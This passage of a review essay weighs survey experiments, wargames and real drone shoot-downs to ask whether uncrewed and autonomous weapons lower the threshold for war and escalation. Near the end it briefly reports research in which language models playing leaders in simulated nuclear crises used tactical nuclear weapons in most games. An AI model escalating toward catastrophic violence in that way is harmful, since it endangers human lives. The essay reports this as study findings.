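However, the survey can't show how many people would have opposed the strike if drones had not existed, because everyone could choose an uncrewed aircraft. Some of the 58 percent who chose one when the enemy was dangerous might have rejected the strike if it had meant risking a crew. In that case, the availability of drones would explain why opposition didn't rise with the danger, as Dawes's argument predicts. A better test would offer one group crewed aircraft or no attack, and another group those options plus drones.

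Schneider and Macdonald found that many respondents also held false beliefs about what drones can do. Sixty percent thought uncrewed aircraft were both more precise than crewed ones and more likely to carry out air strikes, and 67 percent thought they were more likely to survive against strong defences. People who say they prefer a drone may therefore be judging its accuracy as well as the safety of its pilot, so the preference alone is poor evidence of concern for soldiers. McDonald and Walsh used the weather to try to remove this problem.

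### Putting citizens in danger

*Drafting Support for War* (Horowitz and Levendusky, 2011) tested whether adding danger reduces support for war, as it should if removing danger increases support. The study varied how the United States would recruit its soldiers, and respondents were less likely to support a war if the government would use conscription. The National Interest's *Public Cares More about Policies that Impose Costs or Confer Benefits* (2011) quotes the paper's conclusion that there is "strong support" for the argument and that the finding held in several settings.

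Horowitz and Levendusky attributed the effect to self-interest, since a draft could put respondents or their families in danger. This supports Kant's version of the restraint more than Dawes's, which depends on concern for soldiers who may be strangers. If self-interest is the stronger motive, the United States lost most of this restraint when it ended the draft, so autonomous weapons can remove only the remainder.

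A later experiment found that the effect depends on political party. In *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, Kriner and Shen (2016) described a plan to defend South Korea. Telling respondents that the plan would bring back the draft lowered support among Democrats, but less so if they were also told that the draft would share the sacrifice more equally between rich and poor. Neither piece of information changed Republicans' support. So people may object to a draft because it seems unfair as well as dangerous. An experiment on conscription can't easily separate these objections, just as one on drones can't easily separate the effects of safety and accuracy.

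Conscription also changes what people believe about a war. Someone who reads that the government needs a draft may infer that the war will be long and bloody, and oppose it for that reason. This is the same kind of inference as in the drone experiments, and it could make conscription look like a stronger restraint than it is.

### From public opinion to leaders' decisions

Public opinion affects the threshold for war only if it influences the people who decide whether to fight. *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* reports an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament read about a crisis and were told different things about what the public wanted. They were more willing to use force when told that the public supported it. Voters can therefore influence such decisions, though politicians answering a questionnaire don't face the other pressures of a real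 crisis.

Lower public support for war may not lead to fewer wars. In *Drafting restraint*, Max Margulies notes that several studies have found that conscription reduces support for war, but that there is little evidence that countries with conscription start fewer conflicts. He thinks one reason may be that researchers have treated all conscription as alike, when a light draft might not make war burdensome enough to hold a government back. Or voters' doubts may not stop leaders who want to fight. If conscription makes little difference to how often countries start conflicts, it would be rash to assume that drones' smaller effect on public opinion makes a large difference.

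Danger to their own children can also affect how politicians vote. Researchers compared the votes of US Congress members with and without draft-age sons during the world wars, Korea and Vietnam. Those without draft-age sons were significantly more likely to support conscription and other hawkish policies, according to The Intercept's *No Kin In the Game* (2017). These were real votes during real wars, so they are better evidence about leaders than a survey is. But the members were thinking of their own children, and few politicians have a child in a volunteer army, so replacing that army with machines would change this personal calculation for only a few of them.

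Leaders could also respond more strongly than voters do to the prospect of keeping soldiers safe. Walsh and Schulzke cite research that found American officials widely believed the public would not tolerate casualties, although the evidence that the public was so intolerant was mixed. An official who overestimates how much voters care about losses will also overestimate how much political trouble using machines would avoid. The threshold for war could then fall further than surveys of voters suggest. To measure this, researchers would have to experiment on officials or experts, as CNAS did in a survey about aircraft in disputed territory.

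All of these studies measure support for a plan that people have just read, before anyone has died, and that support may not last. Walsh and Schulzke note that the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq were popular at first and lost support as they went on. If machines prevented the kind of losses that turned the public against those wars, they could do more to prolong a war than to start one. The surveys don't test this, although it is half of Dawes's claim. Their results also apply only if voters know about the attack. A government can hide the loss of a machine more easily than the death of a soldier, so voters may never learn of some attacks with machines.

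Walsh and Schulzke, Schneider and Macdonald, and Horowitz and Levendusky all surveyed Americans, who were used to a volunteer army and to enemies with weak air defences. People in a country that expects invasion might react differently. The drones in these surveys also had human pilots. Autonomous drones would keep soldiers about as safe, but voters who value that safety may still object to a machine choosing whom to kill.

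## Surveys on foreign civilians and machines that choose targets

Dawes expects governments to quiet protest over civilian deaths by promising that their weapons are accurate. The promise can make war easier to start only if voters care about foreign civilians and believe it. Voters may also dislike autonomous weapons because a machine chooses whom to kill. That dislike could hold a government back even when concern for civilians no longer did.

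### Whether voters care about foreign civilians

Past wars suggest that Americans care little about foreign civilian deaths. Walsh and Schulzke recount that American forces killed far more civilians in Korea and Vietnam than in drone strikes, with little apparent effect on public opinion. John Mueller reviewed polls from the Second World War to the 1990s and concluded that such deaths hardly influenced the public.

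Experiments suggest that people care a good deal about foreign civilians' deaths once they are told about them. In one that Walsh and Schulzke describe, Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler asked Americans about an imaginary war with North Korea. Civilian deaths reduced support about as much as American military deaths did, although most respondents said that limiting American losses mattered more. Johns and Davies also found in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* that information about civilian deaths lowered support for using force.

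The effect can be large. Just Security's *Social Science Data on Public Reactions to Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties* describes a 2014 experiment by Sarah Kreps in which 52 percent of people asked a plain question about drone strikes approved of them. Approval was 29 percent among people who also read that the government might define "terrorist" too broadly, and 27 percent among those who read that strikes often caused civilian casualties. The drop is bigger than the one Walsh and Schulzke found when troops replaced drones. But both of these groups also read that there might be more civilian deaths than anyone had reported, so some respondents may have disapproved because they distrusted the government.

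Outside an experiment, voters may never read such a statement. Just Security notes that American media emphasised civilian deaths from drone strikes far less than foreign media did. Larson and Savych, cited by Walsh and Schulzke, found that many Americans trust their military to take care and so regard civilian deaths as unavoidable accidents. Concern for foreign civilians was therefore probably a weak restraint in the United States most of the time, but a strong one when the deaths were well known and seemed avoidable.

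### What a promise of accuracy does

Walsh (2015) reported two experiments in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*. In one, the possibility of civilian deaths lowered support for an attack more than the possibility of military deaths or of failure. In the other, he tested how people react when an accurate weapon kills civilians anyway, and he and Schulzke later gave the details in their book.

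In that experiment, respondents each read one of four stories about an American plan to attack insurgents in Pakistan whose hideouts were close to civilian homes. The stories differed in the weapon and in how many of the dead in similar attacks had been civilians. After judging the plan, all respondents read that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

| Attack in the story | Civilians among the dead in similar attacks | Average view of the plan (1 = strongly approve, 4 = strongly disapprove) | Change in satisfaction after the deaths (five-point scale) | Compensation for families (1 = none, 9 = $40,000 or more) |
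|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles from drones | 3% | 2.36 | down 0.63 | 7.06 |
| Missiles from crewed aircraft | 3% | 2.32 | down 0.59 | 6.32 |
| Bombs from crewed aircraft | 35% | 3.01 | up 0.09 | 6.54 |
| Bombs from crewed aircraft | 50% | 3.14 | up 0.09 | 6.46 |

The promise of accuracy clearly raised support, by about two-thirds of a point or more on a four-point scale. The effect was the same for drones and crewed aircraft. In all four stories, no Americans would be at risk, so the extra support must have come from people expecting civilians to be spared. An autonomous weapon would presumably gain as much support if people believed it was as accurate. This is fairly direct evidence for the part of Dawes's argument about civilians.

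However, the stories compared 3 percent with 35 or 50 percent. The lower figure was the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimate for American drone strikes in 2012. A government that replaced such drones with autonomous weapons could promise to cut the civilian share by at most three more percentage points. Unless voters thought existing drones were much less accurate than this, the promise would add little to their support.

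### After civilians die

Satisfaction fell by about 0.6 points among people who had expected few civilian deaths and hardly changed among those who had expected many. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that accurate weapons create a new political constraint, because people come to expect attacks to kill few civilians and are disappointed when civilians die.

The fall in satisfaction is weak evidence for this. People who read about accurate weapons began with a better opinion of the attack, so their opinion had more room to fall, and the deaths may only have lowered it to the same level as everyone else's. A government would then lose the extra support its promise had won but be no worse off than if it had promised nothing.

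The question about compensation avoids this problem because respondents answered it only after they knew the outcome. People who read about drones offered the victims' families about half a step more than those who read about bombs, or a little under $3,000. But they did not consider an apology significantly more important. People who read about crewed aircraft with the same accuracy offered no more than the bombing groups. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that even a remote danger to a crew makes people less generous to the victims, although the story said the crews faced no danger.

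Respondents who read about drones, the most distant weapon in the experiment, were if anything more generous to the victims. This favours the explanation in Dawes's essay, that people merely believe the weapons are clean, over the one his 2022 paper suggests, that distance makes people care less about foreign civilians. Honest reporting of civilian deaths could therefore restore some of the restraint. But such reports come only after attacks have begun, so they are more likely to shorten a war than to prevent it.

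Walsh and Schulzke ran another experiment in which every version of the story involved drones and no danger to Americans. Some respondents read that commanders were confident they could strike when no civilians were nearby. Others read that commanders planned to attack people who merely looked like insurgents, such as men of military age. Support was lower for the careless attack even when the insurgents had tried to bomb the United States. The care that commanders took affected support more than the threat from the insurgents did. Support was also lower when respondents read that an attack would violate international law. When they read that it might, support fell in only two of four comparisons.

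So people still care about foreign civilians when their own soldiers are safe. A government could address this concern by attacking carefully, or by persuading voters that it had. Walsh and Schulzke also warn that the concern might fade if opponents acquired accurate weapons and could strike American forces or territory. It would then be weakest in a war between evenly matched countries, where the most people might die.

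A dissertation by Roblin, described in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, reports six survey experiments in which support fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. When a missile usually hits what its operator aims at, a government will find it harder to call a civilian death an accident. Autonomous weapons might make that excuse plausible again, because the government could blame the software for a death that nobody had chosen. None of these experiments tested whether voters would accept that explanation.

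### A pilot or a program

Polls have found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* found that 61 percent of 18,795 people opposed the weapons and 22 percent supported them. Americans opposed them by 52 percent to 24 percent. India was an exception, with 50 percent in favour and 37 percent opposed.

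Like the polls on drone strikes, these surveys can't separate people's reasons for objecting. A pacifist, for example, would also oppose a crewed bomber. Charli Carpenter found that about 55 percent of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz followed her survey with an experiment in which opposition weakened substantially when the weapons were more useful than the alternatives. Carpenter criticised his article, and he replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Horowitz 2016) that it had started from her survey. Their disagreement matters to the argument about war because an objection that depends on circumstances is a less dependable restraint.

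Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested how far the objection to machines that choose targets depends on error. In June 2022 they gave 999 US citizens a story about a UN force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. A commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could use either a drone whose target a human pilot would choose or one whose target a computer program would choose. Both kept the UN troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents said which drone the commander should use.

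When the story gave no figures for the risk of misidentifying civilians, only 7 percent of roughly 200 people chose the autonomous drone (plausible range about 4 to 11 percent). Other groups read figures from earlier operations. When the two drones were equally likely to misidentify civilians, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled (p = 0.034). When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to do so, the odds were about ten times higher again (p < 0.001). A much larger advantage for the autonomous drone made no significant further difference (p = 0.308).

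Applied to the starting figure of 7 percent, these odds imply that about 13 percent chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal and about 60 percent when it was slightly safer for civilians. Most people preferred a human pilot even at equal risk, so they objected to something besides error. But for about half of respondents, a modest gain in accuracy outweighed that objection. Roughly a third still chose the pilot when the autonomous drone was much more accurate. Some of them may have had a firm moral objection, and others may not have believed the figures.

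People's prior beliefs explain part of the initial dislike. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents who read the story without figures put the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Both estimates are very high. If voters think that piloted drones misidentify targets more than a third of the time, a government could win a good deal of support by claiming that its autonomous weapons rarely do. By both official and independent figures, however, existing drones leave little room for such an improvement.

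### Responsibility and dignity

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often argue that nobody would be responsible for their mistakes. Rosendorf and colleagues told one group that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not significantly change how many people chose the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone people preferred.

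Another common argument is that letting a machine kill a person violates that person's dignity. A month later, the researchers measured this concern by asking 836 of the original participants whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automatic execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity. People who were more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many of them seem to have set the concern aside when the piloted drone was less accurate. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference between the two drones in terms of dignity, although 41 percent thought it was less ethical for the program to do the killing.

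Opponents cite morality more often when pollsters simply ask for their reasons. Rosendorf and colleagues cite a 2020 Ipsos survey in which 66 percent of opponents agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line". People may sincerely hold this view and still give it up when keeping it would mean more civilian deaths, a choice that only the experiment forced them to make.

The findings suggest that dislike of autonomous killing may not replace the lost concern for civilians, because a convincing promise of accuracy reduces both. If Arkin's ethical governor worked, or if voters believed it did, voters would expect fewer civilian deaths and would also mind less that a machine had chosen the targets. Their dislike would be strongest toward unreliable weapons, which already give a government other reasons for caution.

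It might return after a well-publicised mistake. Rosendorf and colleagues cite psychological research in which people tolerated human errors more readily than machine errors. Together with Walsh's results, this suggests that voters might react harshly if an autonomous weapon that was supposed to be accurate killed civilians, though the war would probably have already begun by then.

### Other countries and other uses of AI

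Research on attitudes to drone strikes has mostly studied Americans, as *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) notes. Rosendorf and Smetana's team has since run its experiment on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in *Mind over Metal*. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (February 2026) reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, though overall support was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the earlier result probably did not depend on the Boko Haram story.

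In the largest recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in all nine countries.

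Although the autonomous system had the least support, its average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive weapon, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled objections would have counted for more against an offensive one. Dawes is concerned with weapons that governments send to other countries, so these averages probably overstate how acceptable people would find them.

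The survey also shows which attitudes go with support for military AI. Across the six uses together, each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits to society went with 0.45 of a point more support (95 percent interval 0.43 to 0.47). Each extra point of hawkishness, meaning willingness to accept military force, went with 0.17 more (0.15 to 0.19). The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a whole. It went with lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, but views of AI's benefits were still about four times as strongly related to support for that system.

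People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some respondents may want the technology because they fear that rivals will have it. General worry about AI therefore can't be relied on to limit its military use, and an arms race might turn that worry into support. The survey measured attitudes only once, so it can't show that any of them caused the others.

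The people who most dislike military AI tend to be those least likely to support a war anyway, which limits how much their dislike could do to prevent one. Suppose that 45 of 100 voters oppose a war whatever the weapon, and 30 dislike autonomous weapons enough to oppose any attack that uses them. If the two groups did not overlap, 75 voters would oppose a war fought with autonomous weapons. If 25 of the 30 already opposed the war, the total would be only 50. The real overlap is unknown, but the link between hawkishness and attitudes to military AI is too modest to make it complete.

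### Disliking a weapon and opposing a war

People can approve of a weapon without approving of the war it is used in. Everyone in the experiment with 999 Americans had to choose one of the two drones, including people who would rather have called off the strike. When they had no figures, 93 percent preferred a human pilot, but the experiment did not measure how many would have refused to attack if the autonomous drone had been the only one available. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether uses of AI were appropriate, not whether there was a good reason to fight.

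A government that owns both autonomous and remotely piloted drones can respond to the public's dislike of the autonomous ones by using the piloted ones. Its soldiers are just as safe, and it loses no support. The dislike then affects which weapon the government uses without making war less likely. It could restrain the decision to fight only if piloted drones were inadequate, for example because the enemy could jam their radio links or the government could not find enough crews. Voters would then have to either drop their objection or give up the war.

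Some evidence suggests that people hold on to their dislike of certain weapons even when using them would have advantages. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a January 2023 experiment in which 1,046 American adults read descriptions of military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. Casualties mattered most, but the type of weapon also had an independent effect. Respondents liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often supported a strike with a weapon they liked over a more effective or less deadly strike with one they disliked.

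Autonomous weapons were not on the list, so the experiment can't show where they would rank. If they came to seem as repellent as chemical weapons, people might still dislike them despite good evidence that they were accurate. But respondents most preferred cyberattacks, and Allison and colleagues note that people may regard these as clean and therefore more usable. Autonomous weapons could gain the same reputation if governments persuaded the public that they spared civilians. Rosendorf's respondents changed their preference quickly, which suggests that autonomous weapons don't yet carry a stigma like the one on chemical weapons. For this reason, Rosendorf and colleagues advise supporters of regulation not to rely on the argument that the machines make mistakes, since it would fail if the machines improved, and to combine it with the argument that automated killing is wrong in itself.

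## Experiments on escalation: what follows when a machine is shot down

If a government sends a drone into airspace claimed by a rival, the rival may shoot it down, and the government must then decide whether to retaliate. Neither the surveys on support for attacks nor Dawes's essay covers this decision. If governments care much less about losing a machine than about losing a crew, drones could lead to more clashes between armed states without leading to more wars between them.

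### Three decisions in one dispute

Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017), in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, tested this with a survey experiment that CNAS ran in 2016. Respondents imagined that their country or a close ally was in a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. They said whether they approved of sending the aircraft into the disputed territory, with a 50 percent chance of losing them, and whether they approved of shooting down the other country's aircraft there. Finally, they imagined that the other country had shot down one of their aircraft, and they judged a plan to shoot down its next military plane, crewed or uncrewed.

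The respondents were 259 Americans and 263 Indians from Mechanical Turk, plus 656 people whom CNAS described as experts. CNAS recruited this last group through email, the web and social media. Nearly half of them had served in a military, and almost as many had worked with drones. These were convenience samples, so the differences between the two versions of the story are more reliable than the overall levels of support.

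All three groups were significantly more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. The size of the difference is uncertain because CNAS's text and *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, a news item from the defence electronics association AFCEA, give different figures for the American public.

| Share who approved | CNAS: drone | CNAS: crewed | AFCEA: drone | AFCEA: crewed |
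|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the aircraft | almost 52% | about 42% | almost 70% | 38% |
| Shooting down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% | 71% | 58% |
| Hitting back after a loss | 23% | 64% | 23% | 67% |

CNAS's figures don't match its description of the results. It calls the gap for shooting down aircraft "much smaller" than the gap for sending them, but its figures show a gap of 27 points for shooting them down and 10 for sending them. It also calls the differences statistically significant, which a 10-point gap would not be with about 130 people in each group. AFCEA's figures fit the description better, although AFCEA doesn't say which respondents they come from. Drones therefore raised support for sending aircraft by between 10 and 32 points, depending on the source. The two sources nearly agree on retaliation, support for which was more than 40 points lower after the loss of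 a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft.

Treating each percentage as the chance that a government takes that step gives a rough estimate of how the three answers combine. Out of 100 proposed missions, drones would lead to about 37 shoot-downs and crewed aircraft to about 19, but further shooting would follow about 9 of the drone losses and 12 of the crewed losses. With AFCEA's figures, drones would lead to 50 shoot-downs and 11 cases of further shooting, and crewed aircraft to 22 and 15. In both estimates, drones roughly double the number of shoot-downs but reduce the number that lead to further shooting.

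But the advantage is small, and it would disappear if owning drones led governments to propose about 40 percent more missions, or about 30 percent more by AFCEA's figures. An increase of that size is plausible because many drones cost less than the crewed aircraft they replace and don't put a crew at risk.

The experts' answers on hitting back were very close to the American public's, but Indian respondents were considerably more willing to hit back after losing a drone. For them, the type of aircraft made no significant difference to that decision or to the decision to shoot. CNAS suggests that this could reflect India's long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir. If so, the restraint may be weakest between neighbours who already fire on each other, where a war is most likely to start. Across the samples, people with military service were also more willing than others to hit back for a drone,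 though not for a crewed aircraft.

### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, had military people make a plan themselves, whereas respondents to the CNAS survey could only approve or disapprove of someone else's. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) describes seven games with 28 players in teams of three to five. Lin-Greenberg ran them at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in the fall of 2017 (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*).

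Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations center. In the scenario, the United States was helping Dakastan, a fictional ally, in a border dispute with neighbouring Katunia. A Katunian missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Dakastan, and most of the wreckage fell on Katunian territory. Four randomly chosen teams read that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

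All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. Lin-Greenberg says the sample is too small for statistical inference, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment put all three teams that favoured strikes in the crewed group.

The drone teams joked about their loss, and one officer summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." But all four teams proposed some response, such as a diplomatic protest or a show of force, and three worried about looking weak. One team threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again, and planned to send fighter jets to escort later drone flights. That would have put crews within range of the missiles that had just destroyed the drone, so a second incident could have been much more dangerous than the first.

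The teams that lost a crew were angrier and accepted more risk. Two of them sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. But they also tried to keep the conflict small, for example by striking a single missile site, or hangars where few people were likely to be. A lost crew led to retaliation in every game, but no team set out to start a full war.

A crew can survive a shoot-down, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers and varied what happened to the pilot. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose stronger responses when the aircraft had a pilot, even if the pilot was captured or rescued. Danger to a person seems to matter in itself, which supports the general idea behind Dawes's claim about soldiers.

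The games also had features that could exaggerate the contrast. All the players had military experience, and none faced pressure from voters. Katunia never responded to their moves, so no team faced the consequences of its plan. League and Dawson (2026) warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames give players a strong bias toward action that real decision-makers don't share. This bias may have made the crewed teams too quick to strike, but the drone teams' restraint is more convincing because they showed it despite the bias.

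### More incidents, but smaller ones

The 2017 games can't show whether drones make governments launch more missions, because play began after the aircraft had crashed. CNAS's question about sending aircraft measures that more directly. Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) covers both the decision to launch missions and the response to losing an aircraft. It draws on wargames, surveys and, according to the Belfer Center's *Remote Revolution*, case studies of American and Israeli drone operations.

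*The Remote Revolution* describes two effects, which Vercesi (2026) summarises from a February 2026 talk. Leaders are more willing to start confrontations when their own people are safe, which the book calls moral hazard. But these confrontations are less likely to escalate, because losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. Conflicts therefore become more frequent, but most are less intense. In a review of the book, Schleusener notes that participants accepted a higher risk of escalation when they could use uncrewed equipment.

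The restraint that keeps each incident small also helps make incidents common. If a government knows that losing a drone won't commit it to retaliate, it has less reason to keep the drone at home. Its rival can expect a mild response, so it has less reason to hold its fire. In another of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones if they thought retaliation unlikely.

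How far Lin-Greenberg's evidence supports Dawes's argument depends largely on what counts as a war. He writes mostly about crises that stop short of war, and he says drones have added new rungs to the "escalation ladder", the range of steps between peace and full-scale war. His evidence supports the claim that uncrewed weapons lower the threshold for using force. It doesn't show that they make full-scale wars more frequent, though he denies that drones prevent them. He treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

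His experiments also tested only attacks on a machine. Katunia shot down an unarmed plane, and the Americans had to decide how seriously to take the loss. When an autonomous weapon kills people, the other side has deaths to avenge, even if the attacker's own soldiers are safe. The restraint would then apply to only one of the two governments. In the wars against weaker states that worry Dawes most, the government with dead soldiers would be the one less able to retaliate.

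### Shoot-downs on record

Two incidents between Russia and Turkey in 2015 came close to a natural version of the experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a drone, apparently Russian, that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, as Lin-Greenberg recounts.

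The comparison is useful because the two governments and the wider conflict were the same. But Russia could quietly disown a drone, unlike a pilot, so its silence may have come from embarrassment as much as from indifference to the loss. The jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months, so Russia's response could partly reflect the earlier loss. Even then, Russia struck Turkey's allies rather than Turkey itself.

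On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. The two countries were already close to conflict after Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal. The World (2022) argues that the loss did not lead to a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. This fits Trump's own explanation. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack.

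The case shows that even a very expensive machine may not be worth a war to its owner. It is weaker evidence of what Trump would have done if a crew had died, because governments often hold back in those cases too. In 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. This led to a diplomatic standoff and wrecked a summit, which Lin-Greenberg thinks would probably have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone. In 1969, North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane and killed 31 Americans, and the United States mobilised massive forces. Neither incident led to war. Drones may therefore prevent fewer wars than the games suggest, since real leaders seem slower to retaliate for a crew than the players were.

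The record also supports the other half of Lin-Greenberg's account, that states shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. Russia has frequently flown drones into NATO countries, which typically try to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, MIT News reports, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. Shooting down a crewed jet would have been a graver step than shooting down a drone.

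### RAND's war with thinking machines

In all these cases, people decided how to respond and had time to think. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the research organisation RAND, examines what could happen if machines made some of those decisions. It describes a wargame set in a future East Asia, in which China faced the United States and its allies and both sides had many autonomous systems.

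Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the game's main events in December 2020. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. Later, on the advice of its AI, it sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point of the move, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

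Nobody had died yet, but Japan and the United States decided they had put up with enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China retaliated with a full missile attack on their fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory and the game ended, though the American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

Losing machines delayed retaliation in this game but didn't prevent it. Lin-Greenberg expects the restraint he found to have a similar limit, because repeated losses can weaken a military enough that it has to respond, and a state with few drones would reach that point sooner. China's players may have thought uncrewed ships and aircraft were safe targets. If so, they misjudged how many they could destroy without provoking retaliation, and their opponents' patience after each loss gave them little warning.

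According to the Sasakawa account, RAND's researchers considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces at the front are machines, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are at the front. Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. An autonomous weapon puts machines in both roles, so it may reduce the owner's desire for revenge but increase the chance of a mistake.

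A single game can't show how much either factor contributed. China's players started with an aggressive aim, and might have escalated just as far with ordinary ships and human advisers. Caution also put Japan and the United States at a disadvantage, because China could decide when to escalate and they could only react. A government that expected the same disadvantage in a real conflict would feel pressure to hand more decisions to machines.

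### Decisions at machine speed

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its game. The turns that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes show this less clearly. At one point Japan and the United States made the missile defences on their ships fully autonomous during an exercise, and China only watched. The damaging misunderstandings came from a decision that nobody could interpret and from the belief that machines were safe to attack. Either could have happened in a slow crisis.

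The case for worrying about speed relies more on reasoning and an example from finance than on experiments. In *Army of None*, Scharre compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. Two forces of autonomous weapons could likewise return each other's fire before anyone understood what was happening. Unlike the market's losses, the deaths in a "flash war" could not be reversed, and they would give both governments a reason to keep fighting.

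Speed could remove the pause in which people decide that a machine isn't worth fighting over. Lin-Greenberg's drone teams talked themselves out of strikes in half an hour. One player asked whether they should escalate to deter Katunia, and an army officer on the same team replied that they didn't want to start a war. A defence system that automatically fires back at the missile site would leave no time for that discussion. Programmers could give it a rule against returning fire for a lost drone, but only if they foresaw the situation.

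Automatic fire can also be deliberate. RAND's players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Sending machines is a weak signal, as Gartzke argued, but letting them fire on their own is a stronger one, because the sender accepts the risk of a war that nobody has ordered. Horowitz imagined John F. Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with weapons that would attack any Soviet ship that tried to pass. The threat might have been more believable than Kennedy's word, but he would have had to trust the machines to handle an ambiguous encounter.

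More recent players have been reluctant to take that risk. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, describes a game that Stanford's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025. Keating and a group of Washington staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese commanders in a crisis over Taiwan. They could switch on an AI system to coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area, but it had been only 95 percent accurate in tests. They turned it on and required a human order before it fired. All the other groups also kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

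In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American soldiers on a ship. American politicians called for retaliation, and the two countries came close to war. Because the organisers had planned the malfunction, the game can't show how likely one is. It does show that the restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games doesn't help when a machine kills people by mistake, because the victims' government has the same reason to retaliate as after a deliberate attack.

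Other researchers have replaced the human players with AI. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play leaders in nuclear crises, and that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. They point out that such games provide evidence about language models, not people. The models' behavior may also depend on the rules. In a few games that League and Dawson ran, the models avoided war until one side was explicitly told to settle a border dispute on its own terms. These results matter for any government that lets AI advise it on whether to fight, but a weapon that selects targets doesn't make that decision.

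### Restraint against misjudgement

The evidence that people retaliate less when a machine is shot down is better than the evidence that machine speed causes wars, because it comes from experiments with comparison groups and from real shoot-downs. The evidence about speed comes mostly from analogies and from games without comparison groups. But accidental wars between major powers would be rare even if machines made them much more likely, so experiments with a few teams would probably miss the increase.

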